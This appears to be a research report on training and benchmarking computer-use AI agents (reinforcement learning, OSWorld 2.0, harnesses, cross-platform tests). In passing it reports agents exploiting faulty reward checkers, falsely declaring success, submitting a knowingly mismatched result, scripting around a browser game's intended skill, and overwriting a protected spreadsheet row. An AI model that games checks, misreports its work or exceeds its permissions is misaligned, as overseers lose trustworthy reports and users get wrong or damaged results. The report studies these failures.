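Shen and colleagues also trained Gemma on its own successful attempts while raising the step limit from 10 to 30. As the attempts grew longer, the agent wrote less reasoning per step. Its success rate on WebVoyager, a test on popular websites, rose from 55.8% to 64.8%. Training with a 30-step limit from the start instead lowered the rate to 45.2%. Less reasoning led to errors in some cases. One task required a software project created in 2022, but the agent found one from 2021, wrote that the date didn't match, and submitted it anyway. The researchers suggest that more deliberate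 reasoning at each step could prevent such errors.

The pattern is similar on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, with a limit of 150 steps, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its partial score (the average share of checkpoints passed) from 14.2% to 20.0%, but it completed only five of the 108 workflows (4.6%) at both levels.

The step limit made a larger difference. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 20.0% with 150 steps to 35.8% with 300 and 41.5% with 500, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). With 150 steps, the model probably reached the limit before finishing many workflows, however carefully it chose each action.

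More reasoning effort also brings diminishing returns on the original benchmark. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, going from medium to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's OSWorld score by 3.7 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1.5, far less than going from none to medium. On 99 tasks from OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the harder test, the same increase in effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 43.9% to 54.0% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 38.6% to 33.2%. With so few tasks, chance could explain part of either change. With no reasoning, the two models scored only 17.0% and 5.8% on those tasks, so moderate reasoning seems to matter even more for long tasks than for short ones.

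## How much comes from reinforcement learning in software environments?

Reinforcement learning on live software added between 2 and 14 points on OSWorld in the cases where researchers have published a score for every training stage. The model that gained least had not first been trained by imitation, so the two kinds of training seem to work best together. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning on live software contributed to the leading models.

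In reinforcement learning in software environments, the model practices in running applications on tasks like those in the test, and its reward depends on the state of the machine when the model finishes. Most of the training behind reasoning models does not work this way.

### The training loop

A training run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Several copies of a virtual machine open at the same starting point, and the model attempts the task once on each. It picks its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ.
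2. A checking program inspects the final state of each machine and computes a reward, as on OSWorld.
3. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. An update makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely and those from worse attempts less likely. The machines then reset for the next task.

Suppose the model makes four attempts to change cell B4 to 250 and save the file:

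| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks B4, types 250, saves | 1 | +1 |
| Jumps to B4 by typing its name, types 250, saves | 1 | +1 |
| Clicks B5 by mistake | 0 | −1 |
| Types 250 in B4 but never answers the format box | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the formula GTA1 used for its pointing model, (r − average r) / standard deviation of r, gives each success +1 and each failure −1. Researchers call these numbers advantages and the method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

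The update then adjusts the model to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The "clip" function keeps ρ within the stated range, and ε is often 0.2. If the model had a 30% chance of clicking B4, the first attempt pushes that chance up, but the push stops at 36%. Four attempts are weak evidence, and a larger change could damage other skills.

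Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update makes the fourth attempt's click on B4 less likely even though it was correct. Over many attempts, such errors tend to cancel because correct clicks occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

### Why is this hard with desktop software?

Attempts are slow, with Agent S3 averaging 15 minutes per OSWorld task. If every machine had to wait for the slowest attempt before each update, much of the hardware would sit idle. *COMPUTERRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an asynchronous system in which thousands of virtual machines can keep collecting attempts while separate hardware updates the model. But some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so the developers limit how many old attempts they keep.

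ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 also practised on thousands of virtual machines at once, according to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026). Its multi-turn training covered whole sequences of screens and actions instead of single clicks. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) lists DART-GUI, from 2025, among the larger projects that tried to make multi-turn training stable and efficient.

Success can also be too rare to learn from. If all four attempts fail, all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, a group of four contains both a success and a failure only 19% of the time. A group of 16 does so 56% of the time but requires four times as many attempts. With a 50% chance of success, a group of four contains both 87.5% of the time. Developers therefore usually start with imitation, which makes some successes likely, and then choose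 tasks that the model passes about half the time.

Long tasks make both problems worse. Each attempt takes more machine time, and a single reward has to be spread over more actions. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* proposes saving the machine's state partway through a task, so the model can practise the later steps without repeating the earlier ones.

Faulty checkers can also train the model toward the wrong behavior. If the checker in the example wrongly rejected the second attempt, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0. The first attempt's advantage would rise to +1.73 and the second's would fall from +1 to −0.58, so the update would discourage a valid method. If the checker instead accepted the attempt that never saved the file, the update would encourage the model to stop without saving.

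### ComputerRL: from 15% to 46% in four stages

Lai and colleagues first used a language model to write 103 programming interfaces for six applications, including a spreadsheet, a browser and a media player. Agents could then call these functions as well as use the mouse and keyboard. With no extra training, this raised GPT-4o's score on OSWorld from 11.2% to 26.2% overall and from 6.2% to 27.9% on office tasks. All six applications appear in OSWorld, so an agent using other software would need new interfaces to gain as much.

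They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model that read a written description of the screen. These are its scores after each stage:

| Stage | Score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% | – |
| Imitation of successful trajectories | 31.9% | +16.7 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 42.0% | +10.1 |
| Imitation of its own varied successes | 41.5% | −0.5 |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8% | +4.3 |

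Imitation, the first stage, accounts for 55% of the total gain, and the later stages for 45%. The trajectories for imitation came from several proprietary models attempting about 8,000 tasks. When every model failed a task, the researchers had a randomly chosen model pick each action, which sometimes succeeded.

The stage in the fourth row barely changed the score, but it made the model's choices more varied. When training keeps rewarding the same successful actions, the model tries fewer alternatives. All the attempts in a group then tend to end the same way, which leaves nothing to compare. Lai and colleagues saw progress stall after 180 updates. They collected successful attempts from different points in the training, when the model had used different methods, and trained it to imitate a random selection. The added variety allowed the second round to make progress again. A run that skipped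 this stage earned lower rewards.

The later stages produced the largest proportional gain on tasks that span several applications, where the score rose from 10.8% after imitation to 27.2%. Operating-system tasks gained more percentage points, rising from 54.2% to 83.3%. On office tasks, the second round brought no improvement over the first.

A 9-billion-parameter vision model trained with the same method scored 48.9% on the original test and 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Lai and colleagues report a relative gain of 66% from reinforcement learning, which would be about 19 points if it applies to that model. These scores depend on the programming interfaces as well as the training, so they aren't comparable with those of agents that only click and type.

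### OS-Helix: imitation did most of the work

*OS-HELIX* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation learning and reinforcement learning separately and together. It started from Qwen3.5-27B and let the model use code as well as the screen, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Training | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 56.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.2% | Not listed |
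| Imitation only | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 63.9% |

On OSWorld-Verified, reinforcement learning added 1.7 points when applied to the untrained model and 3.7 points when applied after imitation. If we average these two gains, as in the earlier Claude example, reinforcement learning accounts for 2.7 of the total 19.9-point gain and imitation for the other 17.2.

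The 3.7-point gain equals about 13 tasks. Most of it came from the roughly 50 tasks in GIMP and VS Code, where the trained agent completed about 11 more. Its score on office tasks fell by 3.5 points. The evidence is stronger for a rise in the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts, which went from 70.9% to 76.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2.2 to 9.0 points. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the agent consistent on tasks it could already sometimes do.

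Reinforcement learning raised the score only after a bias towards code was corrected. Yang and colleagues used a variant of GRPO called GSPO, which computes one ratio ρ for each training sample by averaging over all its tokens. A script contains far more tokens than a click, so it has more influence on the average. In an attempt with nine 20-token clicks and one 500-token script, the script would make up 74% of the average. Under this rule, the share of actions that used code grew from 28% to 40%, and the score fell to 60.5%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Giving each action equal weight kept the share at 26% and produced the 66.4%. The averaging rule therefore changed the score by about 6 points, more than the whole gain from this stage.

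Yang and colleagues also used fairly little practice, at most 64,000 attempts using only about 100 machines. They say they lacked the computing power to test how the gain grows, so the method may be able to add more than the 3.7 points.

#### What the imitation stage taught

The 16-point gain from imitation is much larger than the roughly 6 points EvoCUA gained from a similar starting score. Access to code explains much of the difference. With code turned off, so that it could use only the screen, the imitation-trained agent scored 52.1%. Yang and colleagues give two scores for the untrained model without code, 42.6% and 46.6%, so imitation added between 5.5 and 9.5 points in that setting. Access to code alone did not raise the untrained model's score, because the model needed examples to learn when to use code.

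The gain also depended on the teacher model. On the same 800 tasks, trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the score by 12.3 points, compared with 7.5 points for those from the weaker Kimi K2.5.

Removing every example that involved OSWorld's nine groups of applications cut the desktop training data from 31,000 samples to 17,000, but lowered the score only from 62.8% to 62.3%. This is good evidence that the gain from imitation wasn't just familiarity with OSWorld's software. The evidence doesn't cover the reinforcement learning stage, where the gains were concentrated in GIMP and VS Code, which are both among the project's training applications.

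### CUA-Gym: tasks, checkers and software made by models

A person may need hours to write one task with its starting files and checker. CUA-Gym, from XLANG Lab and Alibaba's Qwen team, uses AI agents to do this work. Its public collection has 32,122 tasks, according to its website. They span 110 environments: 16 desktop applications and 94 imitations of web applications such as Gmail, Jira and Salesforce.

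*CUA-Gym* explains how the system makes each task:

1. One agent, the generator, receives the instruction and sets up two virtual machines. One has the files and applications as they should be at the start, and the other has the finished result.
2. A second agent, the discriminator, writes the checking program. It can inspect both machines but can't read the generator's scripts. If one agent did both jobs, the checker might test whether the machine had gone through the generator's own procedure instead of whether the task was complete.
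3. The system runs the checker on both machines. It must give 0 at the start and 1 at the end.
4. A scan rejects checkers with suspicious code, such as a line that sets "verified" to true without testing anything, or one that awards points just because a file exists.

If a condition fails, the agents try again, up to five times. A panel of models then votes on whether each task is clear and hard to cheat, and this vote removed about 3,100 tasks. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times. This step removed another 1,278 tasks that were too easy or that it never completed.

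In one task, the agent has to write a spreadsheet formula that pads employee numbers to five digits, so that 42 becomes 00042. The checker gives 0.4 points for the right kind of formula in the first cell, 0.3 for the same formula in the rows below, and 0.3 if each formula refers to the right employee. Typing "00042" by hand wouldn't satisfy the first check. Partial credit helps when success is rare, because two failed attempts can still get different rewards.

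The web applications are imitations because real sites require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset to an earlier state. One agent researches the original and writes a plan, another builds the copy, and a third tests every button. A script can then give the same email program an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for the next.

#### Results

The developers trained two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All these scores are self-reported, with a limit of 100 steps on OSWorld and no coding tool:

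| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | After | WebArena before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The "before" scores come from the original models, so the gains of 7.6 and 10.4 points include the imitation stage. That stage didn't improve the smaller model, which scored about 53% when reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning alone added about 9 points. After training, the smaller model matched the original larger model, which has 11 times as many parameters.

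This result differs sharply from OS-Helix, where imitation raised the score far more than practice did. The harness may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues tested the same Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a 50-step limit and measured 39.2% with the screen alone, 15 points below the score in *CUA-Gym*. Their imitation training raised the score to 57.3% with code. Some of that gain may have come from the model learning to work within a harness that had limited its performance. The amount of practice also differed greatly. A full CUA-Gym run makes 2,048 attempts per update, or about two million in total.

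Reinforcement learning also led the smaller model to combine actions in a single step, such as typing text and pressing Enter. It went from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, and finished tasks in 33% to 45% fewer steps. It usually kept clicks separate, because their results are harder to predict. The developers think it learned to combine actions because of the step limit, since attempts that run out of steps earn less. Because it combines actions, the trained model can take more of them in 100 steps than the untrained one.

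#### More tasks or more environments?

The developers trained the smaller model in three runs, on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, each starting from a score of 53%. Runs with more tasks scored higher throughout. Scores in the two smaller runs levelled off closer to 53%, while the score in the largest run did not level off before training ended. Three runs on one model can't show how far this trend continues.

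The evidence for more environments is weaker. Testing this with reinforcement learning would have cost too much, so the developers used imitation:

- 10 environments and 3,000 trajectories
- 80 environments and 3,000 trajectories
- 80 environments and 6,000 trajectories

Going from 10 to 80 environments raised scores modestly, and doubling the trajectories raised them considerably more. *CUA-Gym* concludes that a variety of environments brings gains that extra trajectories can't replace. But the comparison has only three versions, and testing that claim would require a fourth, with 10 environments and 6,000 trajectories.

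### Gains from different starting points

The next table includes *ARPO* (2025), an earlier project that trained a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model and reused stored attempts because successes were rare. Lai and colleagues list its scores.

| Project and starting model | Step budget | Before practice | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Not listed | 26.9% | 29.9% | 3.0 | 0.15 |
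| ComputerRL, Qwen2.5-14B after imitation | Not listed | 31.9% | 45.8% | 13.9 | 0.59 |
| OS-Helix, Qwen3.5-27B without imitation | 50 | 46.5% | 48.2% | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| CUA-Gym, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after imitation | 100 | About 53% | 62.1% | About 9 | 0.37 |
| CUA-Gym, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (includes imitation) | 100 | 62.2% | 72.6% | 10.4 | 0.48 |
| OS-Helix, Qwen3.5-27B after imitation | 50 | 62.8% | 66.4% | 3.7 | 0.16 |

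The first two rows use the original OSWorld and the others use the repaired version. All are self-reported.

Unlike the gain from outside harnesses, the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't shrink steadily as the starting score rises. Within CUA-Gym, the stronger model gained more. The scale of training may matter more than the starting score. The largest gains came from ComputerRL and CUA-Gym, which used thousands of virtual machines, while OS-Helix used about 100.

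The scores of UI-TARS-2 and EvoCUA-1.5 also suggest that reinforcement learning helps, but they don't isolate its effect. In the list compiled by Yang and colleagues, UI-TARS-2 scores 53.1%, up from 41.9% for an earlier UI-TARS model, and EvoCUA-1.5 scores 63.2%, up from 56.7% for its predecessor. Both newer models were trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning, but their other training may have changed as well.

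### Can practice keep raising scores?

The supply of environments no longer depends mainly on human labour, because agents can build imitation web applications, each of which can support thousands of tasks. OS-Helix adds to the supply by opening 45 real applications with real documents, images and project folders. But the imitation applications leave out logins, slow networks, traffic limits and rare server errors, so an agent gets no practice with them.

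Automatic checkers restrict the tasks further. Yang and colleagues use only rule-based checkers for reinforcement learning, because a model that judges screenshots is less reliable. The agent therefore gets little practice at jobs whose results a program can't easily check, such as designing a good poster. All the generated tasks are also meant to be possible, so the agent doesn't learn when to give up. Leaving impossible tasks out of the two tests raised its scores by up to 3 to 5 points.

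CUA-Gym also limits how hard its tasks can be. It drops any task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never completes, because the task may be impossible. This rule is sensible for training weaker models, and the larger trained model scored 72.6%, close to Sonnet 4.6's 72.9%. But many of the remaining tasks would probably be too easy for a model as strong as Claude Fable 5 to learn from. Harder tasks would need other proof that they are possible, such as the generator's finished machine state or a human solution.

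Agents may also learn to exploit faults in the checkers. Hiding the generator's scripts and scanning for bad code make this harder, but the developers acknowledge that loose checks can still get through. Their checkers look only at the final state, so an agent that deletes a file and rebuilds it can earn the same reward as one that makes a clean edit. As models improve and faulty checkers account for more of their failures, a larger share of the training updates could teach them to avoid actions that work.

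The amount of computing required is a smaller obstacle for large companies than for universities. A full run on CUA-Gym's smaller model takes five days on 192 Nvidia H200 chips (about 23,000 chip-hours) and 2,000 virtual machines. The larger model needs about 61,000 chip-hours. Most of the computing goes into the agent's attempts at tasks, so the total will rise as tasks get longer.

Whether the gains carry over to software outside the training set is the least certain part. *ARPO* found strong gains on tasks like those in training and hardly any on others. CUA-Gym's models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, whose sites weren't in the training data, compared with 7.6 and 10.4 on OSWorld. The models were trained in copies of OSWorld's virtual machine, which may have helped their OSWorld scores.

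Reinforcement learning raised OS-Helix's score on WindowsAgentArena by 5.9 points, or about nine of the roughly 150 tasks, although the agent had no Windows training data. Imitation had added only 1.5 points. The gains from reinforcement learning came in web browsing, VS Code and the VLC media player, while the score on Windows system tasks fell from 91.7% to 75.0%. The agent had practised with Chrome, VS Code and VLC on Linux, so the result mostly shows that an agent can use a familiar program on a different operating system. Learning an unfamiliar program is a harder test. OS-Helix tested this by removing the test's applications from the training data, but no one has yet repeated that experiment for the reinforcement learning stage.

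## Do the gains carry over to longer and unfamiliar tasks?

The gains carry over only partly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 20.6% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, the longer test that XLANG Lab released in June 2026. At least one newer model completes 31% or more. In a separate test on six platforms, the leading models did better than people on Linux but much worse on iOS and macOS.

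### What OSWorld 2.0 adds

Annotators for *OSWorld 2.0* estimated that a skilled person would need more than an hour for 69.6% of its 108 workflows, though they gave these times as broad ranges. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (individual requests to the computer, such as a click or a command) per workflow, compared with about 30 on the original test. Nearly two thirds of the workflows require at least two applications or web services.

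The test includes 31 self-hosted websites, many of them imitations of services such as Gmail, Slack and online banks, so changes to live sites can't break these parts of the test. In some workflows, new messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. In others, it has to notice that information is missing and ask a simulated user.

A workflow has 27 checkpoints on average. Programs grade most of them, and AI judges account for 11.5% of the points. Unlike the partial score, the binary score that Epoch AI charts gives credit for a workflow only if the agent passes every checkpoint. If an agent had an independent 94% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would complete about 19% of workflows with 27 checkpoints.

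In practice, however, successes are concentrated in some workflows. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of workflows with a partial score of only 54.8%, so it must have done some perfectly and missed large parts of others.

### One reimbursement claim

In one workflow, the agent has to claim back the costs of attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an attempt that took 493 steps:

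1. The agent read the travel policy, which lists an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. It searched the inbox for receipts. One Airbnb receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent had to use the total of $2,353.99.
3. It opened an old expense report to find the employee number and cost centre, which the instruction doesn't include.
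4. It filtered the bank account by "Travel" and compared the charges with the receipts.
5. It wrote a short Python program to put screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The claim earned 0.76 of the points, but the attempt counts as a failure in the binary score because the agent entered a wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The task was difficult because the agent had to keep codes, amounts and requirements correct across hundreds of steps. No individual action was much harder than those in the original OSWorld.

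### The launch results

These models have scores on both tests. OSWorld 2.0's developers ran the models on that benchmark, allowing 500 steps with one tool call per step.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% (self-reported) | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.8% (self-reported) | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% (self-reported) | 8.3% | 41.5% |
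| Qwen3.7 Plus | 73.3% (verified) | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% (verified) | 4.6% | 22.1% |

The models rank in almost the same order on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0, so whatever raised their scores on short tasks seems to help on long ones too. But the differences between models are much larger on OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.8 leads Qwen3.7 Plus by 10 points on OSWorld-Verified, and it completes more than six times as many of the long workflows on OSWorld 2.0. In log-odds, the gap grows from 0.60 to 2.06.

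Small differences in reliability could add up over a long workflow, or Qwen's training could have suited OSWorld's tasks particularly well. The test setup may also have favoured Claude, which used Anthropic's own computer-use tool while the other models wrote Python commands. *OSWorld 2.0* says Qwen ran with extended reasoning turned off, but Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, labels the same score "thinking".

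GPT-5.5, which always sends its actions in batches, completed 13.0% of workflows and had a partial score of 49.5%. It cost about $25 per workflow, compared with $72 for Opus 4.8's best run.

All these runs had an output limit of 16,000 tokens or less, the limit that Anthropic had raised when it repaired its harness for OSWorld-Verified. The limit doesn't seem to have lowered Opus 4.8's score much here, since Steel.dev lists Anthropic's own partial score for the model as 55.7%, less than a point above the official 54.8%.

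### Task length, step limits and batches

Completion fell as the expected human time rose:

| Expected time for a person | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
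| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One workflow is worth 4 to 6 points in each row, so small differences mean little. The overall decline is clearer, but length doesn't explain all the failures, because no model in the table completed more than a quarter of even the workflows under 45 minutes.

Raising the step limit helped up to a point. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of workflows with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. Its partial score still rose from 39.8% to 49.1% between the last two limits, but almost none of that progress produced a finished workflow. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at all three limits. It averaged 95 steps, so it usually stopped long before the limit.

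Batching lets a model send several actions before it receives another screenshot. Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps with batching, compared with 191 calls in 191 steps without it. Its binary score rose from 18.5% to 20.6% and its partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%. Opus 4.7's binary score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score stayed the same. The binary gains amount to about two workflows for Opus 4.8 and five for Opus 4.7, so chance could explain much of them.

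### How agents fail on long workflows

In one workflow, the agent has to fill in a purchase order while a manager posts new budget rules and changes the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet, and Opus 4.7 missed an approval. In another, a pop-up on a hotel site keeps moving, so the close button may have moved since the screenshot by the time the agent clicks. In a third, an agent built a 3D model of a metal bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

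The benchmark's developers had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour of four models from written reports of their attempts, and people checked the labels. Between 75% and 83% of attempts involved stopping too early or wrongly declaring success. Agents had already shown this weakness on short tasks, and it remained after their scores on those tasks improved.

*OSWorld 2.0* labels 46% of Opus 4.7's attempts as showing trouble reading or using the screen, along with 53% of Sonnet 4.6's and 61% of MiniMax M3's. GPT-5.5 had such trouble in only 20% of its attempts, but it relied mainly on code or files in more than 70% of them. These figures suggest that the paper goes too far in concluding that basic control of the interface isn't the problem. However, the labels don't show that this trouble caused the failures, since an agent can misread a screen and recover.

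Using code also lets an agent avoid the skill a task is meant to test. GPT-5.5 reached the required score in a browser game by inserting a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys.

### Progress since June

Later scores come from different releases and testers, so a single ranking would be misleading. The table takes Snorkel AI's results from *OSWorld 2.0* and companies' self-reported results from Steel.dev.

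| Model | Tester | Binary | Partial | Release and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | Release not named |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% or 44.3% | 68.3% or 77.7% | Release not named |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Not listed | 70.6% | Average of five runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release |
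| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% | August release, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not listed | 69.2% | August release, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with modified tasks and grading |

Comparisons within one company's results are safer. In OpenAI's figures for the offline subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. Anthropic's figures show a larger rise, from 55.7% for Opus 4.8 to 70.6% for Opus 5. Both Opus models scored 83.4% on the older OSWorld-Verified, so that test had stopped detecting improvements that matter for longer tasks.

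An agent can earn a high partial score and still finish few workflows. The agent company Simular reports a partial score of 73.0% for its Sai agent, higher than the one Anthropic reports for Opus 5, but a binary score of only 28.3%.

#### Which Opus 5 score is right?

Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at each of five levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, one entry has a binary score of 31.43% and the other 44.33%. The page gives no reason for the difference.

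A single run on all 108 workflows can't produce 44.33%, because 47 successes would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. With 108 workflows or fewer, only 43 successes out of 97 would give that score. If the score came from one run, it therefore leaves out 11 workflows. Counting all 11 as failures would lower it to 39.8%, still well above 31.4%.

Something else probably differed too, because the two partial scores are between 4 and 9 points apart at all five effort levels, which is more consistent than chance alone would usually produce. A change of release could be one cause, but it may not explain the whole gap, since Snorkel AI also lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%, compared with 32.0% in Meta's own run on the August release.

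The question is still open, but 31.4% is the safer figure. The partial score in the same entry, 68.3%, is 2.3 points below Anthropic's five-run average of 70.6%, while the other entry's partial score, 77.7%, is 7.1 points above it.

### A harness for long tasks

Elaborate harnesses had stopped adding much on OSWorld-Verified by 2026. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, report larger gains on long tasks. Their system, from August 2026, divides the work among three roles:

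- **A manager** keeps a written record of what is finished, what is missing and what the agent has learned. It can't see or touch the computer, and it sets one subtask at a time.
- **An executor** carries out the subtask. It starts each round without the history of earlier actions.
- **An auditor** inspects the result but can't change it. The manager marks something as finished only if the auditor found evidence for it.

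This design targets lost information and false claims of success, two weaknesses seen in the launch results. With Qwen3.7 Plus in all three roles, the binary score was 8.3% (nine workflows), compared with 2.8% (three workflows) in the official run. The partial score was 35.2%, compared with 21.5%.

The comparison isn't controlled. The official run used one action per step, while the new harness could assign subtasks to the screen or a command line. The new harness also used 3.6 times as many output tokens and allowed up to 25 rounds, with up to 30 minutes for the executor in each. Some of the gain may come from the command line or the extra computation rather than the record and the audits.

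Ma and colleagues also tested Opus 4.7 on a subset of the benchmark. Its score rose from 20.0% to 34.3% according to their abstract, but from 20.6% to 35.3% according to their results table. Both pairs correspond to 7 and 12 completed workflows, out of 35 for the abstract's figures and 34 for the table's. Five more successes on so few workflows could be due to chance. The baseline also used single actions again, so part of the gain may come from batching, which alone had raised Opus 4.7's score by 4.3 points on the full benchmark.

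WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine screen and command-line work, provides better evidence. Qwen3.7 Plus passed 51.8% of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. When LongHorizon-Harness managed Claude Code, the same model passed 80.7% but used 2.3 times as many tokens.

In one of these tasks, the agent using the simpler setup detected that a dialog box wasn't responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the agent recorded the problem and moved on to the missing evidence, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92.

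### Other platforms

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November on 300 tasks, with 48 for each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. The models worked from screenshots and had at most 300 steps for each single-platform task. Programs checked the final state.

People averaged 67.5 steps per task, compared with 15 on OSWorld, but needed only 201 seconds. OS-Omni is therefore more informative about unfamiliar platforms than about work that takes hours. These are the success rates of people and the three best models:

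| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| All 300 tasks | 76.5% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 59.7% |

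With 48 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The differences between Linux and the two Apple systems are much larger than that. Differences in how hard the tasks are for people don't explain them either, because people's success rate hardly varied across the six platforms.

One possible explanation is that the models had more training on Linux and Android. Developers can easily copy and reset Linux machines and Android emulators, and several published training projects use OSWorld's Linux machine. The macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware, which makes large-scale training harder. But nobody outside the companies knows which systems these three models were trained on. The software that passes actions to each device also differs, and it may work less well on iOS.

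New applications seem to be less of an obstacle than new operating systems. Sixty percent of the tasks use programs the researchers wrote, including nine browser-based ones that run on Linux. The leading models still did well on Linux and the web, perhaps because the programs resemble familiar ones.

Alibaba's models did much worse than their OSWorld scores suggested. Qwen3.8-Max, with a self-reported 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 6.3% of the Linux tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, which scored about 60% on OSWorld, completed none. Training too narrowly for OSWorld could cause such a drop. But a score of zero could also mean that the model and the harness didn't work together properly, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

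The strongest models had trouble keeping track of their work here too. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel application, a different agent made five bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

### Which causes seem to transfer?

The best evidence is for gains from stronger models. Opus 4.8 completed more workflows than Opus 4.7 under the same settings, and Anthropic's partial scores rose another 15 points with Opus 5. Alibaba reports a binary score of 19.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3.7 Plus in the official run and 8.3% with LongHorizon-Harness. Alibaba doesn't name the release it used, but the newer model seems to have raised the score more than the new harness did.

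Harnesses probably help more on long workflows than on short ones, because the agent has more to remember and check. LongHorizon-Harness mainly gives the agent a reliable record of its progress, while earlier harnesses helped it point accurately at items on the screen.

Allowing more steps also helps, up to a point. Yutori reports that its Navigator n2 earned a partial score of 45.5% with 150 steps, 62.0% with 300 and 65.2% with 500. Repeated attempts might help too, but ten attempts by Opus 4.8 would cost more than $700 per workflow, about a hundred times what Agent S3's ten attempts cost per task on OSWorld.

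The evidence doesn't show the separate effects of demonstrations, reasoning training and reinforcement learning, because the leading companies haven't published OSWorld 2.0 scores for one model after each stage of training.

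## How closely do computer-use scores track general capability?

Computer-use scores track general capability only loosely. Three models with almost the same score on a broad index of AI ability scored 23%, 63% and 75% on OSWorld-Verified. Training aimed at computer use probably explains much of that gap. Among recent models, most of which have had some such training, the more capable ones still tend to score higher, especially on long tasks.

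Scores that depended only on general capability would keep rising as laboratories improved their general models, whereas gains that came from special training would slow if developers stopped investing in it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

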